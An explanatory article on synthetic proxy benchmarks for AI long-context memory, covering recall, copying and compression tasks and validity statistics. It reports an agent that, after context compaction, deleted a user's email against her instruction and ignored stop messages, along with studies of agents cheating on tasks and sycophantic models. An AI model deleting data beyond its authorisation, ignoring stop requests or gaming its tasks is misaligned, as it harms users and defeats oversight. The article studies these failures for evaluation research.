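# Synthetic benchmark tasks as proxies for hard-to-evaluate capabilities of AI models

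## What is a synthetic proxy task, and why are such tasks used?

A synthetic task is a test whose items are generated by a program, so the people running it know every correct answer in advance and can set the length and difficulty. Researchers use such tasks mostly as proxies for measurements of language models that would be too expensive, slow, dangerous or ill-defined to take directly. This only works if a model's score on the task is informative about the broader capability the researchers care about, and they often take that for granted.

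A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, is a typical case. The poster hid one sentence in a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham, recommending a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and asked GPT-4 to find it. The inputs ran from 60,000 to 120,000 tokens (a token is a unit of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one). GPT-4 found the sentence every time. The poster presented this as a challenge to earlier research, which had found that models struggle to use information in the middle of a long input.

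Developers reason in much the same way. The AI company Anthropic's 2024 announcement of its Claude 3 models, reproduced by AIwire (2024), had a heading about "Near-Perfect Recall". DailyAI's *Anthropic releases Claude 3 which beats GPT-4 in benchmarks* (2024) quotes the figure behind it, an accuracy above 99 percent. Anthropic wrote that its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6 "holds and tracks information over hundreds of thousands of tokens", and cited a harder test of the same kind. The model scored 76 percent on that test at one million tokens, against 18.5 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Holding and tracking information involves much more than finding a planted item, though Anthropic's claim may well be true. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from a database vendor, describes a common assumption that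 models with near-perfect scores on planted-sentence tests do equally well on long inputs of every kind. Chroma tested 18 models and found them less reliable as the input grew.

These claims are about long-context memory, which is a construct, meaning a capability that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. A criterion is the real task or outcome they check a proxy against. For the sandwich test, a sensible criterion might be whether a model reading a 100,000-token contract file notices the one clause that changes its answer when nobody has told it to look for one.

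A model's context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take in at once. Most current models process this text using attention, which refers back to every earlier token when producing the next one, so the memory they need grows with the input. A fixed-state model has a memory of constant size, so it must compress or discard information as it reads.

### Why not test the capability itself?

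Researchers use synthetic proxy tasks partly because reading long inputs takes a lot of time. A text of 100,000 tokens is roughly as long as a novel, and grading a model's answer to a real question about it takes someone who has read it carefully. If the question is about a sentence planted in the text, the correct answer is already known, and a program can quickly generate a thousand more such items at any length.

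Some capabilities also lack an agreed right answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives "harmlessness" as an example of something that benchmarks (standard test sets) try to score while people still disagree about what it is.

Realistic trials can be slow and expensive. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch, with a limit of ten hours per run. Because of the cost, they used only three of the benchmark's twenty papers and ran each configuration twice on each task. On another benchmark, agents had up to ten hours on an expensive processor to train a small model, and the error bars were so wide that the researchers drew no conclusion from the results.

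Testing on real tasks can also be dangerous. The most direct way to learn whether an agent respects a ban on deleting files is to give it files that matter, which few people are willing to do. Rare failures make this problem worse because detecting them takes many trials. An agent that misbehaves in none of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate close to 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, an agent that handles thousands of sessions a day would fail dozens of times daily.

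Generated tasks are also harder for models to memorise. Models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and published test questions end up in it. A program can generate fresh questions, which Bean and colleagues recommend for keeping a benchmark current.

### Why memory over long inputs matters for safety

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. In her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she said this "has been working well for my toy inbox". Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. In compaction, when a session nears the limit of the context window, the software around the model has a model write a summary, discards the earlier text and continues from the summary. Her instruction was lost in this process. The agent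 started deleting mail and ignored several messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to her computer to end it. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1542*.

The toy inbox served as a proxy for the real one. It had the right kind of content but lacked the real inbox's length, which was what mattered.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent a similar instruction, compacted the session at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a scripted message that urged the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletion. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and the summary lacked the instruction in 28 of those. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions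 fell to 13.

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never lost control when they had the full original text or a compacted version that kept their constraints, but they lost control in 87 percent of cases when the compacted version omitted them. The damage therefore seems to come from the missing rule rather than the shorter context. It is less clear why Wang and colleagues still saw 13 violations with the rule restored. In one session they describe, the summary had also recast the job as deleting promotional mail, and a restated rule would then conflict with what reads like an order.

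The most direct reason to care about memory is that an agent needs it to stay within its limits. A model that oversees agents needs it too, because it will supervise poorly if it loses track halfway through a long record, even if it is otherwise capable. Runs on the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used average several hundred thousand tokens. Rather than read all of that themselves, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine the records and report which rules had gone missing.

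Long plans also depend on memory. One model in the same study, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when the software compacted its context at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when it did so at 260,000 or later. Two models with larger context windows did not show this effect. Overestimating a model's memory is dangerous when someone relies on the model to remember a prohibition, and underestimating it is dangerous when someone relies on the model being unable to complete a long harmful project.

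### From a score to behaviour in use

Anyone who uses a proxy infers a capability from the score, then infers from that capability what the model will do in use. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, explains that users care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark, because the capability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

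A high score is weak evidence of a capability when a model can earn it some other way. A model asked to find a sentence about sandwiches among essays on start-ups might find it just because it is out of place. A model may also have seen the questions before. Bean and colleagues point out that models do significantly worse on newly written questions resembling those of GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. A model can also have the capability and still score badly. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a specific format, so a correct answer can be marked wrong because of its punctuation. Kearns points out that large models do better than small ones on nearly everything, so when statisticians try to extract a "capability" from many scores at once, the result is often a proxy for model size.

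A model can fail to act on a capability it clearly has. In those 13 sessions of the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails even though it had just received the instruction again. No memory test would have predicted that. Even a perfect score on the sandwich test would have given Yue no warning, because that test runs inside a single context window and never triggers compaction.

More realistic benchmarks do not automatically fix this. For the two models with larger windows, Salle and colleagues found that scores hardly depended on how early compaction began. Yet when agents had to rebuild a program under three anti-cheating rules, the first summary lacked about one of the three on average, and the tenth nearly two. The score depends on whether the finished program works, so the loss is invisible in it. (The researchers could not show that the missing rules caused any cheating: in their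 runs the cheating started before the first compaction.)

### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of how to justify interpreting a score as a measure of something unobservable. Four kinds of evidence come up often.

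A test has content validity when its items are a fair sample of everything the construct covers. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam, to show how this can fail. Students take AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with larger numbers, where models struggle.

A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with the real outcome. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests job applicants with blocks. He doesn't care whether they can manipulate blocks, but their scores may predict something he does care about. Synthetic tasks are often used this way, and it doesn't matter that a task is artificial if the prediction holds.

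Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other measures of the same construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. It correlates at .68 with an established anxiety scale, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none, and at .45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers say he is.

Discriminant validity means that a test does not correlate with measures it should be unrelated to. The imaginary test has negligible correlations with social class and vocational aim, so it is unlikely to be measuring academic ambition. Discriminant validity is harder to show for language models, given what Kearns found about size. A memory test that correlates as strongly with grade-school maths as with other memory tests may be measuring little more than model size.

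The criterion used to judge a proxy can itself be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch and now trust more than touch.

Research on compaction has a modern version of the puzzle. In a synthetic test, Wang and colleagues had a program insert constraints into long transcripts. The summarising methods they tried kept 17 percent of the constraints on average. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions, and 81 percent survived the next summary. The artificial insertion is probably not the main reason for the gap, because Wang and colleagues also tried constraints that occurred naturally in software bug reports, and no method kept more than 28.6 percent of those. The two studies used different summarising methods, and two of the crudest that Wang and colleagues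 tested kept none of the inserted constraints, which lowered the average. The constraints also differed. In the real sessions the largest group described features to build, and summaries lost only 6.2 percent of these, compared with 36.8 percent of the instructions about what to leave alone. So the 17 percent is a bad estimate of how many constraints a summary will keep for a typical user, though the synthetic test did point to a real weakness.

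### How often do benchmark builders check?

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark. They started from 46,114 papers in the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a small language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers selected and examined the final 445.

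Of these papers, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested. That leaves about 41 percent of the benchmarks with a definition that most people in the field would accept. Constructed tasks, which include handwritten stories and dialogues as well as synthetic tasks, made up at least part of 40.7 percent of the benchmarks. Fewer than one in ten used a complete real-world task.

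Of the papers, 53.4 percent offered evidence that their benchmark measures what its name implies, though merely suggesting that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. The most informative check for a proxy is a comparison with a more realistic setting, which 31.2 percent of the papers made. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

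These percentages are less precise than they look. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those that spread by other routes, such as the planted-sentence test. That test circulated as a free code package, PyPI's *Needle In A Haystack*, whose description explains how to run the test but does not define long-context memory.

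## How do recall, copying and compression tasks work?

In the planted-sentence test, a trained model answers a question about ordinary prose. Researchers who design new kinds of model instead train a small network from scratch for a few minutes on strings of meaningless symbols, then check whether it can look up, copy or compress new strings of the same kind. They hope to spot a weak design before anyone pays to train a large version, though results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

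*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas et al., 2024) collects six of these tasks into a suite called MAD, for mechanistic architecture design. The working hypothesis is that an architecture is good mainly because it performs a few simple operations on tokens well, so each task is meant to isolate one operation.

### Recall

In-context recall, the first MAD task, isolates direct lookup. The model reads a list of keys and values, and must return the right value whenever a key comes up again. The suite uses a form that Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Zoology*, called multi-query associative recall. Here is their example:

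A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, followed by A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. At each position, the model has to check whether the current token has occurred before and, if so, output the token that came right after the earlier occurrence. The program reshuffles the pairs for every sequence, so learning in training that A goes with 4 doesn't help the model.

Earlier versions of the task had a single query, always in the same place, and often used fewer than 50 symbols. Gated convolutions, a family of designs that mix tokens through largely fixed filters, solved these versions almost perfectly but still predicted real text worse than attention did. Arora and colleagues traced 82 percent of that gap, on average, to tokens that complete a pair already seen in the passage, such as the second "Rice" in a text about Tim Rice. Real text requires many such lookups, at irregular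 distances and from a large vocabulary, so Arora's team built those features into the task. Researchers still use their generator, as in *Memory by Design* (2026), which ran it with 8,192 symbols and 4 to 64 pairs per sequence.

### The other five MAD tasks

Fuzzy recall works the same way, except that keys and values are one to three tokens long. A model might read that "a d" goes with "b" and "d a f" goes with "e g", and then have to answer "e g" when "d a f" appears again. Matching a single token isn't enough, since "a" and "d" occur in both keys. The model must group neighbouring tokens into a unit, as a reader must to tell "blue sky" from "gray sky".

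In noisy recall, the program scatters irrelevant tokens between the pairs. The targets stay the same, but the model has to ignore these tokens. They always come from a separate set of symbols, so the model can learn during training which symbols to skip.

Selective copying tests memory for order. The input is a string of symbols with blanks mixed in, followed by empty slots. The model must fill the slots with the symbols in their original order, skipping the blanks. For example, given "a, c, blank, t, blank" and then three slots, it must fill them with "a", "c" and "t".

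In the compression task, the model reads a random string that ends in a special marker and must encode the whole string in the single vector (a list of numbers) it produces at the marker. A small second network receives only this vector and a position, such as 7, and must output the symbol at that position. Poli and colleagues included the task because studies of trained language models had found that early layers gather information from several tokens into one.

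Memorisation differs from the other tasks because the input doesn't contain the answer. The whole experiment uses one fixed list of key-value pairs. The program gives the model keys with their values blanked out, and the model must fill them in from what it learned in training. This tests how well a model stores facts in its weights, separately from how well it remembers what it has just read. The designs the researchers compared performed almost equally on this task.

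| Task | Baseline | Hardest settings |
|---|---|---|
| In-context recall | 128 tokens, 16 symbols | 1,024 tokens; 128 symbols |
| Fuzzy recall | 128 tokens, 16 symbols | 1,024 tokens; 128 symbols |
| Noisy recall | 128 tokens, 16 symbols, 20% noise | 1,024 tokens; 128 symbols; 80% noise |
| Selective copying | 256 tokens, 16 symbols, 16 to copy | 1,024 tokens; 128 symbols; 96 to copy |
| Compression | 32 tokens, 16 symbols | 256 tokens; 128 symbols |
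| Memorisation | 128 facts, each shown about 32 times | 4,096 facts, each shown about once |

For every task except memorisation, Poli and colleagues also cut the number of training sequences in steps from 12,800 to 800. They changed one setting at a time and averaged each design's accuracy over all the variations. They tried each design with six combinations of training settings and kept the best run, so that a poor choice of settings wouldn't make a good design look bad. They gave every fixed-state design the same total memory, 4,096 numbers, because a bigger memory raises scores on its own.

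### How many pairs fit in a fixed memory?

Suppose a model has read n key-value pairs and may have to return any of the values. If the keys are given in advance, only the values take up memory. When each value is one of v possibilities, there are vⁿ possible lists of values. The model must end up in a different state for each list, because two lists that leave it in the same state will get the same answers, and some answer will be wrong for one of them. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ states, so 2ᵇ must be at least vⁿ, and b must be at least n × log₂(v).

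Storing one of 8,192 possible values takes 13 bits, since 2¹³ is 8,192. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so it can store the values for at most 5,041 key-value pairs, however the model encodes them. Fewer will fit if the state must also record which keys appeared.

Attention avoids the limit by using more memory as the input gets longer. Each attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token. The attention model in MAD has two such layers, each 128 numbers wide, so it stores 512 numbers per token and passes the fixed-state models' 4,096 at the ninth token. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proves that any recurrent model that solves multi-query recall exactly needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input.

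### Why trained models fall short of the ceiling

The figure of 5,041 assumes a perfect code, with every bit of the state doing useful work. Trained networks store things much more loosely.

Linear attention, a fixed-state relative of attention, shows why. Its state is a square table of numbers, S. For each pair, the model multiplies the key vector k by the value vector v to make a table of the same size, and adds that to S. To look something up with a query vector q, it multiplies S by q, which returns

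Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ

A lookup returns a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how closely its key matches the query. If the keys are all perpendicular, the wrong values get zero weight and the lookup returns only the right one. But a table with 64 rows and 64 columns (4,096 numbers) has room for only 64 perpendicular keys. With more than 64, some keys overlap, and looking up one value also returns parts of others.

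Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained several designs on multi-query recall with 8,192 symbols, half of them keys and half values. The best designs retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers of state, or about 128 pairs from a state of 4,096 numbers. With 4,096 possible values, each value takes 12 bits, so at 16 bits per number the ceiling would be 5,461 pairs, more than forty times as many. Accuracy fell smoothly as they added pairs, which fits gradually increasing interference between pairs better than a fixed limit that is suddenly reached.

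Recall also depends on how a design uses its state. In a 2024 study, Arora and colleagues found that designs with equal amounts of state differed a lot in recall. Among existing designs, Mamba, a widely used fixed-state design, made the best use of a small memory, while two convolutional designs did far worse. The bound is the same for all of them, so it can't be used to predict which will do well.

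MAD's recall task needs far less memory than fixed-state designs have. Its largest vocabulary has 64 keys and 64 values, so storing a value for every key takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits. A fixed-state design that fails therefore has enough memory but hasn't learned the lookup. Most current designs do learn it. In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) tested four established designs with a single layer each, and all four scored 1.000. Their scores differed on other tasks, ranging from 0.81 to 1.000 on selective copying and from 0.72 to 0.77 on compression.

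Ordinary training can also leave much of a model's memory unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted from their small experiments that a single layer with as much state as one in their language models (about 130,000 numbers) could retrieve roughly 3,600 pairs. They then trained such layers on inputs with 4,096 pairs, and two designs retrieved 3,442 and 3,018. Yet a language model with layers of this kind, after standard training on web text, could not reliably copy from its input, while a comparable attention model could. Further training on copying fixed this. The researchers suspect that ordinary text contains too few examples of recall to learn from, since only 1.7 percent of the tokens in their sample completed a rare word pair from earlier in the passage. A language model that scores badly on recall may therefore still have an adequate memory, and a design that recalls well when trained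 on recall may not do so when trained on ordinary text.

### Copying

Copying a string is an especially demanding form of recall because the model must return every token in order. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs and then experiments to compare transformers, which are built on attention, with models that have a fixed-size memory, including state-space models such as Mamba.

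The proof for transformers shows how a model with two blocks can copy a string. The model finds the place in the input where the last n tokens it has written occur, then writes the token that follows. This fails only if some run of n tokens occurs twice in the input, because the last n tokens may then match more than one place. For a random string of length L over D symbols, the probability of such a repeat is less than L²/Dⁿ. With 1,000 random letters and n = 8, the method fails on fewer than five strings in a million. Longer strings need a slightly larger n, so the network's width only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

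The proof for fixed-state models is a counting argument like the one for recall. Once the model has read the input, its output depends only on its state. If it has |S| possible states, it can produce at most |S| different outputs, so it can copy at most |S| of the Dᴸ possible strings. When the state has even slightly fewer bits than the string, the model gets more than half of all strings wrong. Attention also has to store the string, and Jelassi and colleagues note that its memory grows with the input at nearly the lowest rate that copying allows.

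In the first experiment, the researchers trained networks to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers and Mamba each had about 160 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). Mamba needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformers to learn the task, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, did not learn it at all. With strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed only about ten times as many examples as a transformer, and the LSTM about a hundred times as many.

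The counting argument doesn't explain this result. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit in 89 numbers of 16 bits, and the Mamba network's state had more than 780,000 numbers. The network was held back by how hard the task was to learn.

The next experiment tested whether the networks could copy strings longer than those they were trained on. After training on strings of at most 50 tokens, all of them copied perfectly at those lengths. As the strings grew longer, accuracy fell to zero almost immediately for Mamba and the LSTM. It fell more slowly for transformers, at a rate that depended on how they encoded token positions. Transformers using RoPE, a common method, did much worse than those using two alternatives. Transformers using a third alternative, derived from the paper's proof, copied almost perfectly up to 1,000 tokens. So a transformer can also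 fail a copying test for reasons unrelated to the size of its memory.

The researchers then tested whether a trained transformer uses the method in the proof by inserting repeated runs of tokens into the strings. Runs of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy began to fall at five, as expected if the model finds its place by matching about five tokens. This makes the copying result more informative than a score alone, because it links success to a known mechanism and shows which inputs will make the model fail.

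Finally, they tested language models that other teams had already trained on ordinary text, giving each one a made-up phone book and asking for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size, so ordinary language-model scores did not reveal the problem. These models are small and old, and the experiment with Lindqvist and Orvieto's retrained network suggests that training explains part of such gaps. The counting argument applies to newer models too, but it is conclusive only for inputs that exceed the state.

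### Compressing a sequence and compressing text

Compression has a different meaning for text files, where it refers to saving space by exploiting regularities. A language model can do this because it can encode the next word in very few bits when it predicts that word well. How well it compresses depends on how much it has learned about text.

MAD's strings are random, so they have no regularities that a network could use to compress them. A string of 32 symbols, each equally likely to be any of 16, takes 128 bits to encode, and nothing a network learns in training can reduce that number. The score therefore reflects how well the network can store a string in a vector and read it back.

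Dubinin and colleagues conflate the two senses of compression when they justify the storage task by citing the link between lossless compression and generalisation, which depends on prediction. This is risky, as their own results show. The LSTM beat a newer version of Mamba on the storage task, 0.749 to 0.721, but was far worse at predicting web text, with a perplexity of 31.6 against 18.7 (lower is better). One pair of models is thin evidence, but it's enough to show that a design can do well at storage and badly at prediction.

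Memory and knowledge of language affect each other when a model has to store real text. Jelassi and colleagues asked language models to copy passages from the web, first intact and then with the words shuffled. All the models copied the shuffled passages less accurately, and Mamba's accuracy fell more than the others'. On shuffled passages 300 tokens long, even the largest Mamba model scored zero. Ordinary prose is predictable, so a model that knows the language may have less to store.

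### What the tasks leave out

The designers deliberately used meaningless symbols in these tasks so that the right answer is unambiguous and a model has no basis for guessing it. Even in fuzzy recall, a key must match token for token. Arora and colleagues point out in *Zoology* that real language often requires looser matches, such as between synonyms.

Lindqvist and Orvieto tested how much the wording of a prompt affects recall. They took trivia questions with a supporting document, replaced the answer in the document with a different one, and checked whether models gave the replacement. When the question kept its original wording, an attention model gave the replacement 16.4 percent of the time and a linear-attention model 14.4 percent. When the prompt ended with the exact four words that came before the answer in the document, they gave it 73.8 and 60.3 percent of the time. The exact match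 made lookup much easier and widened the gap between the designs from 2 to 13.5 percentage points. A recall task that supplies the exact key will therefore overstate both how well a model finds things and how much the choice of design matters to someone who asks questions in their own words.

The tasks also make it clear which information is relevant. Noise and blanks have their own symbols, and each query contains the key to look up. Jelassi and colleagues varied when the model received the key in a lookup task. In one version, the model read a string and then a short key from it, and had to output what followed the key in the string. Fixed-state models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the key came before the string, the same kinds of model handled longer strings perfectly, because they could ignore everything except the key and what followed it. This differs from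 work such as checking a contract, where the reader often doesn't know in advance what to look for or when it will matter.

These tasks also never require a model to judge what is worth keeping. In a recall task, each pair is equally likely to be tested, so a model whose memory holds only 95 percent of the pairs scores 95 percent whichever ones it loses. The instruction that Summer Yue's agent lost mattered more than any email in her inbox, but in a recall task it would be scored as one missing item among many.

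## How can a proxy be checked against the capability it stands for?

A task that tests recall of a prohibition in the same way as any other item could still be a good proxy for obeying prohibitions, if the models that score well on it are also the ones that obey them. Researchers can check this by comparing scores on the two tasks across many models and estimating how much of the correlation comes from general capability. They can also train a model on the proxy and test whether it improves at the real task, or look inside the model for components used for both.

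### Comparing scores across models

The usual check is to run many models on both tests and compute a rank correlation. It is 1 when both tests put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Suppose the models that come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on a recall test come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th at reviewing contracts. Four models are off by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

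A high correlation across five models could easily be luck. With 10 models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.34 to 0.95 by the standard approximation, and with 35 models the interval narrows to about 0.64 to 0.89. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used 15 models, following earlier advice to use at least ten, and gives a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. At that standard error, two unrelated tests will occasionally correlate at 0.5 by chance. Fifteen models are enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but not a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6.

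The real uncertainty is usually larger than the formula suggests, because the formula treats the models as independent when many are closely related. The public leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 models built on just 64 architectures.

A good proxy can look bad when it is saturated, meaning that most models score near the maximum. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 99 and 98 percent on a 100-question test. The better model will tie about 21 percent of the time and score lower about 18 percent of the time. If most models are in that range, their order on the proxy is largely noise and will correlate poorly with the capability. This is easy to fix in a synthetic task, since its designers can make it longer or harder until the scores spread out.

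Mixing very weak and very strong models instead inflates the correlation. If five strong models all beat five weak ones on both tests, but the two tests' orderings within each group are unrelated, the rank correlation over all ten is still 0.76. If the proxy ranks each group exactly backwards, it is 0.52. Both correlations look respectable, but the first proxy would not help someone choose between two strong models, and the second would mislead them.

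Researchers sometimes shorten a benchmark to save money. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that a small sample of questions is more likely to rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark when their performance differs more. So a correlation between a proxy and a capability is most useful when it comes from models about as similar as the ones somebody has to choose between.

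Even benchmarks in the same field disagree about which of two models is better in a fair number of cases. *Benchmark^2* (2026) measured their agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs of models. The 2024 AIME exam had a τ of roughly 0.62 to 0.71 with other mathematics benchmarks. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.62 means that the two tests rank 19 percent of pairs in opposite orders.

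A rank correlation also doesn't measure how well the models perform. If three models score 90, 95 and 99 percent on a recall test and 10, 20 and 30 percent on contract review, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though none of them is good enough to review contracts.

### Separating out general capability

Two tests can agree just because better models do better on both. If general capability can itself be scored, a partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains once it is held fixed:

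(r_pt − r_pg × r_tg) / √((1 − r_pg²)(1 − r_tg²))

Suppose a proxy correlates at 0.8 with both its target and general capability, and the target correlates at 0.9 with general capability. The partial correlation between proxy and target, controlling for general capability, is (0.8 − 0.72) / √(0.36 × 0.19), or about 0.31. With 35 models, the confidence interval around that figure includes zero. The figure is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the proxy's correlation with general capability were 0.85 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would drop to 0.15.

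The proxy in this example still predicts the target, but a general capability score would predict it better, and the proxy adds little to that score.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They worried that developers could present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most (the first principal component), which captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then computed the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

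Several benchmarks were hard to distinguish from capability tests. ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, correlated at 0.82 with the capability score. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, correlated at 0.81. QuALITY, a long-passage comprehension test that researchers had used in work on supervising AI, correlated at 0.89. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. Scores for avoiding sycophancy correlated at −0.67 with capability, so the more capable models were more inclined to repeat the answer a user preferred.

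It's hard to guess from a benchmark's subject how its scores will correlate with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions with ambiguous context and another with the ambiguity removed. Scores on the ambiguous set correlated with capability at −0.37, and scores on the other set at 0.77. Two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also gave different results. Root-mean-square calibration error correlated with accuracy at 0.20, but the Brier score correlated at 0.955 because it combines calibration with a term that tracks accuracy.

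The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are dated, and 26 is a small sample. The 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, has an interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.81, which extends into the range below 0.40 that Ren and colleagues count as low. They warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. For example, a test scored by tossing coins would have almost no correlation with capability or anything else.

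Kearns fitted a latent factor model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. A latent factor model treats each task score as a weighted sum of a few unseen capabilities plus an error specific to that task. Principal component analysis has no such error term, so a task's quirks, such as an awkward answer format, can affect the capability estimate.

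The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the scores predicted from model size. Adjusting for size probably doesn't correct enough for general capability, because size accounted for only 12 to 52 percent of the variation in scores on the tasks he reports, and a recent small model can be better than an old large one.

In the standard factor model, one dominant factor explained 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared, and it correlated with model size. Kearns then let scores rise along an S-shaped curve and included model size as an influence on the capabilities. With these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41, 36 and 14 percent. He interprets them as simple counting and parsing, reasoning and semantic intuition, and keeping track of something over several steps. The last is the closest to memory, and it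 appeared mostly in the largest models.

His comparison casts doubt on his view that the single factor was only a proxy for size, because a version with the curve but without size split almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 percent. The split seems to come mostly from the curve. All three new factors still vary with size.

The new capability estimates also predicted scores on unseen tasks only slightly better than a method based on principal components. Kearns held out one task at a time and predicted the scores of the best fifth of models. The average error was 1.156 with the new estimates and 1.473 with principal components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from a single task. A clearer description of the capabilities behind the scores may not give better predictions. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) likewise reports that structural and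 predictive tests of validity disagree about economic benchmarks.

Even after controlling for capability, two tests might agree for other reasons. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same capability correlated no more than those meant to measure different ones. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge predicted their similarity better than whether they shared a concept. The result held when the researchers replaced their default judge with another. If a model grades both a recall test and a contract test, the two might agree partly because some models write in a way that the grader scores highly.

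Researchers can also control for too much. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers need a theory of how capabilities relate before they can decide which tests should correlate. In its example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. If memory helps models reason, a general score built from reasoning tests already partly measures memory. Controlling for that score then removes part of what a memory test is supposed to measure, which makes a valid proxy look worse than it is.

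### Training on the proxy

Correlations between scores on the synthetic task and the real one come from comparing models that differ in many ways. Researchers can instead intervene on a single model by training it on the synthetic task and checking whether it gets better at the real one.

Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2025), in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, did this with number look-ups. Each prompt contained 85 short dictionaries of integer keys and values, and the model had to report the value of one key and which dictionary it was in. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 350 of these prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo already got about 99 percent right, so they trained it on 150 examples of a harder version, in which each key was a group of numbers, some of which also appeared in other keys.

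The real task was to answer a question from 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. Before training, GPT-3.5 Turbo did well when that document came first or last and worse when it was in the middle. Training on look-ups made performance depend less on the document's position, and improved it by 10.5 percent when the document was tenth. This helped more than training on the question-answering task itself with about the same number of tokens.

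Two controls make this more convincing. In the first, some prompts supplied a template for the answer, so the model mostly had to learn to find the value, not how to phrase it. Models trained with templates generally did better on the real tasks. In the second, Mistral's scores on five general benchmarks changed by about half a point at most, so the training hadn't simply made it better at everything.

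Mistral no longer improved significantly when the other 19 documents were relevant to the question but did not answer it. In the look-up task, a wrong key is just a different number, and training on it evidently didn't teach the model to reject plausible but useless passages, which are common in contracts and email threads.

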